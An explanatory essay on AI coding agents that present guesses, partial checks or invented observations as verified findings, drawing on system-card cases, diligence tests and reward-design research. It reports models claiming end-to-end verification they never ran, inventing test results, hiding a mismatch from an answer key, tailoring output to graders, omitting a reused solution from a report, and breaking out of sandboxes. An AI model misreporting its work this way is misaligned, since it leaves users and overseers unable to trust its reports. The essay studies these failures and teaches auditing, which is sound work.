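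The uncertainty accumulates across these small steps. Suppose the agent gave the copy a 70% chance of being complete. If it was complete, there is a 90% chance that the report program lost the orders, and if the program did lose them, a 60% chance that the time-zone code is to blame. The probability that every step is right is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 38%. By the agents' own estimates, the diagnosis is more likely wrong than right, but the programmer sees it stated as fact. The second agent's agreement adds almost no evidence, because it started from the first agent's assumption.

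This chain is invented, but real transcripts contain some of its steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an early version of the model auditing expenses. The model noticed that one receipt fell under several rules, so adding up the charges would count it twice. In its reasoning, it decided to include both charges and mention the overlap, but the final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

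### Guesses, partial checks and invented results

A report can overstate what the agent knows in three ways:

| Kind | What the report claims | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Untested guess | "The refresh ran that evening" | Read the schedule and assumed the job had worked |
| Partial check reported as a full one | "I tested the whole report" | Tested the date filter on its own |
| Invented observation | "The log shows no errors" | Never opened the log |

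An untested guess may well be right, and the agent can fix the problem by testing it. A partial check is harder to spot because the session's record contains a real command and its result, but that result supports a narrower claim than the one in the report. An invented observation does the most damage to the rest of the report, because a reader who finds one has to look up every other result the agent quotes.

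### What Anthropic found in 886 sessions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 counts such reports in everyday work. The two names stand for one model with different safeguards. Before its release, Anthropic's staff used a nearly final version for their own research and engineering, and the company took a sample of 886 of these uses. Claude screened the transcripts with two prompts. One looked for clear problems that seemed fixable, and the other for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped similar issues into clusters. Three of the clusters concern claims without enough evidence:

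| Cluster | Count | Share of 886 |
|---|---|---|
| The model states an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| The model reports work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| The model invents key details it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

If these clusters don't overlap, they cover about one use in 15. Anthropic illustrates each with a case.

In the example for the largest cluster, a user had just launched a change to a live system and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude searched for one kind of error, found none in ten minutes, and reported that the launch looked healthy and that errors had not changed at all. An hour later, it still saw no reason to switch the change off. By the time Claude noticed its mistake, the system had logged about 77,000 errors under other names.

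Claude also misjudged the size of the incident, estimating 37,000 to 54,000 affected requests when the real number was around a million. The records it counted left out requests that hung until the caller gave up or a one-hour limit ended them.

Later, Claude listed a third type of error as part of the incident, and the user asked whether it was sure. The alert for that error had fired at 21:34, about three and a half minutes before the change took effect, so the change could not have caused it. The claim came from a subagent, a separate Claude instance that handles part of a task and reports back. The subagent had written in its note that the alert came four minutes before the launch. Claude relayed the note without noticing that this timing ruled out the explanation.

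Anthropic files this case under unverified guesses, but Claude overstated its findings in more than one way. It reported "healthy" after searching for only one error name, though the result of that search may have been correct. It also blamed the change for the earlier alert, an untested guess that comparing two times would have refuted. Near the end of the session, Claude said that the data had been right all along and that it kept leaving the detail that mattered out of its prose. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence about the cause, although this one fits the transcript.

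In the case for the second cluster, a user asked Claude to rebuild a custom workflow that produces a revenue report. Claude checked the code without running it, validated how the steps connect and simulated the permission rules. It was also supposed to run the workflow, but it didn't. It told the user that it had verified the workflow "end-to-end" and that the run should go through. The user ran it immediately, and it failed. All of Claude's checks had passed, but a workflow can pass them and still fail when it runs.

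In the third case, a user was looking for bugs in a feature that stores credentials, such as the tokens programs use to log in to other services, and wanted help writing up the results. Claude suspected that two credentials with the same name, stored in different vaults, could collide. It created a session to test this but did nothing in it. In the report, it still called the choice of credential "indeterminate" and warned that one customer's requests could go out with another customer's credentials.

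Some 60 turns later, the user asked whether there was any proof. Claude checked the session and found no events in it. It conceded that "indeterminate" implied it had seen varying results, when it had never looked. The collision may still be real, since an invented test result isn't evidence against it. Because it could be a security hole, the sensible next step is to run the test.

Anthropic also describes several sessions of typical value, and in one of them Claude checked a description in the code and found it inaccurate. The company chose the failures partly for their severity, to support its judgement that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers.

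### What the counts cannot show

Mythos 5 stated a guess as fact in 4.6% of the sampled sessions, but this rate can't be assumed to hold for all sessions. The sample comes from one company, whose employees know the model well and give it demanding engineering work. The rate is also measured per session, not per claim. The session about the release ran to at least 482 turns and may have contained hundreds of claims, while a session with a single short question offers few chances for error. The sample also includes sessions in which there was nothing to verify.

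The screening can be wrong in both directions. If Claude finds a share *s* of the real cases, and a share *f* of the cases it flags are real, then

$$\text{real cases} = \text{flagged cases} \times \frac{f}{s}$$

Alongside the counts, Anthropic doesn't give the share of flagged cases that are real or the share of real cases that the screening finds. If 90% of the 41 flagged cases are real but the screening finds only half of all real cases, the sample contains about 74 real cases, or 8%. If only 60% of the flagged cases are real but the screening finds 95% of all real cases, the sample contains about 26, or 3%.

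An undercount seems more likely to me than an overcount, though the figures can't settle it, because each case was noticed when something outside the model contradicted the model's explanation. The release caused an incident, the workflow crashed, and a user doubted the collision. If nobody had run the workflow during the session, the transcript would have ended with a confident message and little to alert the screener.

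Chance also makes the rates uncertain. Even if the 886 uses were a random sample and the screening made no mistakes, the three cases in the smallest cluster would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.07% to 1%, and the 41 cases with a rate of roughly 3% to 6%. Without a similar count for human engineers, the figures can't show whether people make such claims less often.

### Short tests of diligence

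Tests with known answers avoid some of these problems. Anthropic ran four kinds of these tests on Mythos 5 and compared the results with those of Claude Opus 4.8, a model it had released shortly before.

In the first kind, Claude receives a dataset and a small program for analysing it, with a flaw hidden either in the data or in how the program handles them. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed the problem every time but responded differently. In one example, two of 42 records had no age, and the program counted both as age 0. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained how to undo the change. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, which it called a convention, and noted that they lowered the results. Leaving the two records out would have raised the mean age from 35.2 to 37.0. The user could find the problem in both reports, but calling the zeros a convention makes a defect sound intended.

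Another test measures whether models report failures honestly in their summaries. Anthropic took coding transcripts from earlier training runs in which a test had failed, a feature was missing or the model had made a design decision without approval. In every one, the original model had misled the user in its final summary. Anthropic asked the tested models only for a summary, which removed the pressure to continue the work, and sometimes praised the good job Claude had supposedly done. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half of the time. Mythos 5 left them out slightly more often than Opus 4.8 but much less often than the rest. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary summaries because Anthropic chose transcripts in which a model had already misled the user, but the company expects the ranking of the models to hold in real use.

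In the investigation test, Claude answers questions that look easy but require following function calls through several files of a codebase. Guessing from a variable's name gives the wrong answer. Mythos 5 missed one question, doing about as well as Opus 4.8.

The last kind tests overconfidence by asking for the exact command for a tool that was not in the training data. In one version, Claude had no way to look the command up, and Mythos 5 always correctly admitted that it didn't know. In the other, the user quoted a teammate's example with a subtle mistake, and Claude had tools for checking it. Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first, while Mythos 5 was more likely to run the faulty command and correct itself afterwards. In a harmless setting this takes a few extra seconds, but if the command deletes something, the deletion happens before Mythos 5 corrects the mistake.

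Anthropic describes all four evaluations as "toy". They are short, and the company expects these failures mainly in long sessions. The release case fits that expectation. A test with 42 records contains little to notice besides the flaw, while a model in a session with hundreds of turns has to remember which of its earlier statements it checked.

### Confident answers that were guesses

Opus 5, which followed in July 2026, did even better on such tests. It found the flaw in the data every time and nearly reached the top score in a test with a teammate's faulty command. It also reached the right conclusion on every problem in another investigation test, separate from the one about function calls, where it had to find out why a job was failing. Confusing evidence in this test could mislead a model into taking a healthy machine out of service. The right decision was always to leave the machine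 alone, so a model that never acts would get full marks. Anthropic notes that an older model, Opus 4.7, outscored Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not more thorough in its investigation.

According to Anthropic, alignment problems were not a major theme in feedback from people who used Opus 5 before its release. The problems they did report included overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on made-up data and often followed by theatrical retractions. Some users also saw the model keep verifying answers it had already verified.

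A review of the model's training found the same weakness. Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, various Claude models read around 400 transcripts in full, and people examined the notable claims. The clearest worrying pattern was a final answer that sounded more confident than the reasoning behind it. On one cube-folding puzzle, the model wrote in its reasoning trace that it couldn't make out the drawing clearly and that B was the typical answer. It then told the user that, looking at the drawing, only one option kept the diagonals consistent. The model had invented this observation without doing the analysis it described.

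Most such cases involved mathematics, but the review also found some in programming. Once, the model set out to check the first example in its head, wrote "trust", and submitted its program. It also sometimes invented the output of programs. In another case, it settled on the answer 0.85 several times in its reasoning, then reported 0.82 without explanation.

Anthropic reports a "surprising number" of overconfident answers in training but gives no rate. It reports that when the model was used inside the company, less than 0.01% of monitored outputs seriously misrepresented the computation behind them. In its example, the correct subtraction gave 3,300, which was not among the question's ten or so options. The model guessed that the answer key expected 3,600 and left a figure out of its explanation to hide the mismatch.

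This rate is not directly comparable to the much higher 4.6% for Mythos 5, because the two have different units and different thresholds for what counts. For example, if one completion in 10,000 contained such an answer and a session had 200 completions, about 2% of sessions would contain at least one.

Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the Opus 5 assessment with internal records. According to its review, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and did not discuss how the model passes on subagents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable, revised the text, and said it would develop new measures of overconfidence and study multi-agent settings. Near-perfect scores on the short tests are therefore poor evidence that a long diagnosis is sound.

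### Newer models and other developers

Anthropic has since released stronger models. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeats the judgement that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found these models communicate more clearly than their predecessors, although a clear report can still rest on a guess.

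The counts for Mythos 5 may not apply to these models, because behaviour can change a great deal between versions. To give an example from a different area, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weak sandbox in 39% of test scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The new models also say more often than other recent Claude models that they suspect they are being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a test of diligence may check its work more carefully than usual.

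*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding from an exercise with teams of scientists that Mythos 5.2 overestimates how novel small variations on existing work are. The model is overstating novelty here, though, and not making a claim about a test.

In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi reports the results of OpenAI's tests on conversations in which users had flagged false statements. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. These figures measure factual accuracy, not whether the model claims to have run tests that it didn't run. They still matter for a diagnosis, because adding more claims can offset the benefit of making each one more accurate. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with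 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. With a 4% chance per claim and 13 claims, it has a 41% chance.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran tests for the Opus 5 card and found discrepancies between the model's reasoning and its output in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5, 5.4% for Opus 4.8 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. The test scenarios were about sabotaging safety research, so these rates don't apply to debugging, but they do suggest that models released weeks apart by the same company can differ greatly in how far their reports match their reasoning.

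### Auditing a diagnosis

A programmer can't look up an error rate for the report on the screen, but can check the report itself. Four questions are enough for each claim:

1. What did the agent run or open?
2. What was the result?
3. Would the result have been different if the claim were false?
4. Has anything changed since that could make the result out of date?

The answers should come from the agent software's record of commands and outputs, not from the report. In Anthropic's cases, the first question would have been enough to expose the mistake about the credential collision, because the test session was empty. The third would have exposed the mistakes about the revenue workflow and the healthy release. The workflow's static checks would pass with or without a fault at run time, and a search for one error name can't detect another. Comparing times, as the fourth question requires, would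 have shown that the change didn't cause the earlier alert.

Asking the agent directly can help. In a test where Claude models could come across leaked answers, Anthropic found that they nearly always admitted seeing them when asked in a follow-up message. They were less reliable without a follow-up. Even when instructed to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one. But "Are you sure?" is a poor question, because models may also give in when they are right, and an apology, like the original claim, is not a test result. Asking for the command and its output is better.

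Suppose the agent in the shop delivers this report:

> The date filter lost the three orders because it handles time zones incorrectly. The copy refreshed normally that evening, so I ruled it out. I confirmed in the log that the filter dropped the orders. I corrected the filter and verified the fix end to end.

The report sounds thorough. The session's record gives a different impression:

| Claim | What the agent ran or opened | Result | Different if the claim were false? | Changed since? |
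|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refresh worked | The configuration file | The file schedules a refresh | No | No |
| The log shows the filter dropping the orders | Nothing | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| The fix works end to end | The filter's own tests | All passed | No, the tests don't use the copy | Yes, the agent edited the filter again |

The table contains a guess, an invented observation and a partial check that is out of date. None of this supports the main claim about time zones. The programmer should undo the edit and look for the orders in the copy, which the agent never did.

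A good report on the same fault might read as follows:

> The copy of the database was out of date. At 9:10 I searched the database and the copy for the three missing orders and for three others from the same hour. The database had all six, and the copy had only the other three. The job's log shows that the refresh failed last night. You ran the refresh at 9:25, and the report then showed 1,040 orders instead of 1,037. I didn't change any code. I don't know why the refresh failed, so this could happen again.

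Here the record supports each claim:

| Claim | What the agent or programmer ran or opened | Result | Different if the claim were false? | Changed since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy lacked the orders | A search for six orders in both places | Three missing from the copy | Yes, the copy would have all six | Yes, the refresh filled the copy |
| The refresh failed | The job's log | An entry for the failure | Yes, the log would record a success | No |
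| The stale copy caused the wrong count | The refresh, then the report | 1,040 instead of 1,037 | Yes, the count would still be 1,037 | No |

The claim is about the copy at 9:10, so the "yes" in the first row's last column doesn't weaken it. The last row holds only if nothing else changed between the two reports. If a colleague had installed a new version of the program at 9:20, that could also explain the rise to 1,040.

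A programmer who reads in this report that the agent doesn't know why the refresh failed will look into the job next. If the report had said "problem solved", the programmer would have had no reason to investigate until the next failure.

An agent that can't run the decisive test can still report honestly. If the next refresh had already filled the copy and there was no log, it could write: "A stale copy is the most likely cause, but I couldn't confirm it. Both later stages keep the three orders when I run them on their own. If the copy records when each row arrived, those times would confirm or rule that out."

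## Training choices that make untested conclusions more or less likely

Training partly determines whether an agent admits that it couldn't confirm a diagnosis or simply names a cause. Many common rewards favour a confident guess, while others favour admitting doubt. However, a model can learn to admit doubt without learning to run a test.

### What a guess earns

When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, a model with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of 0.05 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward for correct answers worked much like this.

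Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring that favors guessing over admitting ignorance is a main reason language models still produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including SWE-bench, mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers on a scale, and an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

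Their remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1−*t*). If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a model with a 0.6 chance of being right, the choice depends on the threshold:

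| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

Kalai and colleagues call such tests "open rubric" evaluations in the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). They want developers to add them to existing benchmarks because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that companies compete on.

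Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to learn from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. No training text mentions a refresh job that failed in one shop last night, so the model has to look it up, guess or admit that it doesn't know. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

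The 2025 paper supports this account with theorems and the survey of benchmarks. It doesn't train the same model under both scoring rules, so it establishes an incentive without measuring its effect. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The other is that human raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, and training on their ratings can reinforce such responses. Changing how benchmarks are scored would not address either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

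The definition of a hallucination also matters. According to *Innovation* (2026), Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, a forerunner of this work, counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the distribution of documents the model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it said the shop's refresh had failed, even after reading the job's log. The 2025 paper instead classifies statements as valid or erroneous, which suits a diagnosis better.

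### What reinforcement learning does to "I don't know"

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training covers. Larger models were hardly better. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites similar findings by Song, Shi and Zhao, whose work includes *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025). *Answering the Unanswerable* also reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but answer anyway, which would mean that they fail partly by not reporting what they detect.

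Penalizing wrong answers during training can make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) compares two rewards for factual questions. The first gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, and the model became more accurate but stopped abstaining altogether. The second gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and the model abstained so much early in training that it never recovered.

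This happens because an answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a hard question 16 times, is wrong 12 times and says "I don't know" 4 times. If a wrong answer earns −1 and "I don't know" earns 0, the mean reward is −0.75. Each "I don't know" gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so the model learns to abstain on this question, although it might have learned to solve it with more practice. Once all 16 responses are "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so training no longer reinforces any of them.

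*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. A scoring rule can be right for grading a finished model and still fail as a training signal. Other teams have successfully trained models with this kind of reward, so the collapse isn't inevitable.

If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, a model with probability *p* of being correct earns 2*p* − 1 on average by answering. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold for answering at *p* = 0.5. TIAR instead makes the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model's attempts at the question succeed. "I don't know" earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half of them succeed, and −1 if all do.

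A model making a diagnosis would be more helpful if it named the missing information than if it only said "I don't know". *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards models for doing this. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" scores 0.3, and the model gets another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. On an answerable question, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "I don't know" scores −1.

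Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to a question being answerable, and a 60% chance to getting it right if it is. Guessing scores 0.18 on average. A vague "I don't know" scores −0.09, but one with a correct explanation scores 0.40. In the shop example, this scoring would favor a response that says the refresh job's log is needed. If the model is certain that the question is answerable, though, even a wild guess scores higher than "I don't know".

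All these rewards train a model to choose between answering and abstaining. They can change what the agent in the shop reports, and Abstain-R1 could make that report more useful, but they give the agent no reason to open the log.

### Paying for an accurate probability

An agent can also name a cause and say how probable it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this. If the model gives an answer with stated confidence *q*, its reward is

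$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared gap between confidence and outcome is called the Brier score. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is therefore highest when the model's stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right, since any other number increases the second term. When confidence is set this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the stated confidence is 0.6, and 0.20 if it is 1.

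If the reward gives too much weight to calibration, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. For example, if the Brier score counted double, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21, or −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* concludes that correctness must carry more weight than calibration. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded calibration alone, also encourage deliberately wrong answers.

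Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

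| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, about what it would have if it claimed near-certainty about every answer. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The calibration reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10.

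Asking a model to consider its doubts helped much less than training it with a calibration reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without such an analysis. If larger models behave similarly, adding "say how sure you are" to a prompt probably won't produce a reliable number from a model that never learned to give one.

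The model was still somewhat overconfident after training with the calibration reward. On unfamiliar datasets, it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. An agent with this weakness could name the date cut-off as the explanation with 70% confidence in one session, then the stale copy with 70% confidence in the next.

Later work has had mixed success with this reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt with Qwen3-14B. In the longest run, which lasted 437 training steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly. One possible reason, suggested in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that the model can learn only from confidence values it already produces.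 If it states about 0.9 in every attempt at a question, there is no attempt with 0.6 to reward more highly.

Other researchers have modified the method. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the confidence statement separately because the two goals can conflict. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning. That could matter for a diagnosis, where a "probably" in the reasoning can disappear before the final report. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the same reward to train models to reason about a distribution of answers, which for the missing orders would mean giving each explanation a probability.

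In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the model couldn't look anything up, so the training changed how it described its answers but not how it checked them. If a model honestly reports a confidence of 0.4 in an explanation, a programmer may still decide to test it.

### When a test earns its cost

Now suppose that the agent can run a test before it proposes a fix. The test costs 0.1 points, perhaps because the developer deducts points for computing time, and raises the chance of a correct fix from 0.6 to 0.95. If a correct fix earns 1 point and a reliable grader checks it, the agent earns 0.85 on average with the test and 0.60 without it. The test is worth more under some rewards than under others:

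| Reward | Best score without the test | Score with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Wrong answers cost 3, "I don't know" earns 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| A grader approves 80% of explanations, tested or not | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

In the second row, the agent's best choice without the test is to say "I don't know", so the penalty for wrong answers makes the test almost three times as valuable as under simple grading. A penalty that changes only how a model words its answers when it has no tools could therefore also encourage it to check when it has them. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. The collapse that *KARL* describes could also occur here if the agent learned to abstain before it learned that testing raises its score.

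In the last row, the grader can't check the explanation, so running the test only lowers the reward. But the developer can make testing worthwhile without verifying every explanation. If a reliable check covers a random share *s* of them and the grader treats the rest alike, the test adds 0.35*s* to the expected reward. This exceeds the 0.1 deducted for testing, and so raises the reward overall, when the developer checks more than about 29% of the explanations.

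The grader also has to check whether the agent tested its explanation. If an agent moves the date cut-off after a later refresh has completed the copy, a grader that looks only for 1,040 orders in the report will approve the fix. This reward encourages the agent to check the number but gives it no reason to test whether the cut-off caused the error.

### A verdict that no test can confirm

Some claims are harder to check than others. One failing example proves that a function is faulty, but if its possible inputs are unlimited, no finite set of passing tests proves that it is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies how this difference affects training.

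In the main programming task, a model sees a Python function and a description of what it should do. Half the functions are correct, and the other half contain one small change that makes them fail. The model can call the function correct, which earns *b* points without any check. Or it can call the function buggy and supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program runs both this function and a correct version on that input, and awards *r* points if only the correct version gives the right result.

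For example, one function should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression but subtracts 2 from *n* instead of 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and *n* = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, the model labeled this function correct when it always picked the most probable token at each step, but 3 of 8 randomly sampled responses contained a valid counterexample.

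The researchers could have run hidden tests to check the verdict "correct". They deliberately didn't, so that each faulty function would stand for a bug that a real developer's tests miss. On such a function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. If a share *p* of the model's counterexamples work, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. A simple comparison predicts that honesty survives training if

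$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the two programming models found a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts. If a valid counterexample and an unchecked verdict earn the same reward, attempting a counterexample earns, on average, 0.735 times as much as giving the unchecked verdict. To make up the difference, the reward for a valid counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked verdict.

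Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of faulty functions that the model called buggy. They tested the prediction in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, and counted a run as collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In the mathematics task, the unchecked verdict was "I don't know", because a grader can't tell whether the model could have solved the problem. If the reward for that answer is too high, a model can learn to give it even on problems it could have solved.

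Below a ratio of 1, the outcome depends on whether the model improves in time. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker rewarded better evidence. On one set of logic puzzles with a ratio of 0.95, all four checker runs fell towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest, while all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. On harder puzzles with a ratio of 0.92, no checker run recovered, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

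Even above the threshold, honesty can drop at first. Half the functions really are correct, and each reward for calling one of them correct also makes the model more likely to say so about a faulty one. The full condition is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted towards the cases in which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from the correct functions. This pull is strong early in training and fades once the model gives the right verdict on most correct functions. On the programming task, honesty fell nearly to zero before it recovered. A developer who stopped the run at that point might wrongly conclude that the reward didn't work.

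Rewarding honest attempts much more causes the opposite mistake. At a ratio of 2, both programming models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52% of them and called the rest buggy. A debugging agent trained with a similar reward might report faults in working code, which is also an untested conclusion.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest training with a generous reward until the model produces better evidence, then lowering the reward. In three runs on the harder puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest at the ratio of 0.92, whereas training at that ratio from the start had failed.

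In some collapsed models, the researchers could still read the right verdict from internal activations, using a simple classifier they had fitted before training. These models had kept the information but stopped reporting it. Rewarding valid counterexamples changes more than the model's wording, because the model has to produce evidence that a program checks, and more of its counterexamples are valid as training continues. The models in this study were small, and the researchers chose rewards that make bluffing easy. A large agent that can run its own tests might find valid evidence more often, which would make honesty easier to sustain.

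### Writing for the grader

Developers often use a language model to grade qualities a program can't measure, such as how well an agent communicates. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 examines how this affected a related version of the model. A model has what Anthropic calls grader awareness when it internally represents its work as something a grader will score.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each coding transcript and used a tool to translate the model's internal activations at those tokens into short descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions mentioned grading. The tool can produce false descriptions, so the researchers also compared the activations with patterns from prompts about graded and ungraded work, and the results broadly agreed.

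Grader awareness was common in some training tasks, although the model almost never mentioned it in its text. It was mostly a background expectation of a grade, but the descriptions sometimes suggested that the model was choosing its actions to please the grader. This happened almost exclusively in tasks that Anthropic had classed as vulnerable to such exploitation, and it became more frequent in those tasks during training.

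The researchers suppressed the activations corresponding to grader awareness to test whether it affected behaviour. The model then flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, praised its own conduct less, and declared less often that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, but its solutions changed little.

Anthropic considers these effects mostly superficial and sees no cause for concern about the model's alignment. In this experiment, suppressing grader awareness changed the model's wording much more than its work. The effects still matter to someone reading a diagnosis, who may take "I made a judgement call here" as a sign of care when the model wrote it partly because a grader rewarded such phrases.

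The same card describes a coding agent working on a project whose version history contained the finished solution. The task didn't forbid using that solution, and the agent matched part of its code to it. In its trace, the agent justified this as ordinary engineering, while the translation tool's output described reasoning that had to look like good practice. The agent's final report presented a clean result and didn't mention the existing solution, so a grader that saw only the report would have had no reason to mark it down.

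The training results may not carry over fully to everyday use. Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic's internal work. When the researchers made training prompts look more like real requests, the three habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so it can't be the whole explanation. The version they studied also differs in important ways from the released Mythos 5.

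### Answering more or abstaining more

Anthropic trains Claude to answer when it is confident, decline when it isn't, and avoid inventing facts or sources. A comparison of two of its models shows more than one way to improve at this. The company tested them on four sets of factual questions, without search or other tools, and scored each model by its right answers minus its wrong ones. Abstentions counted as 0, so this is the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5.

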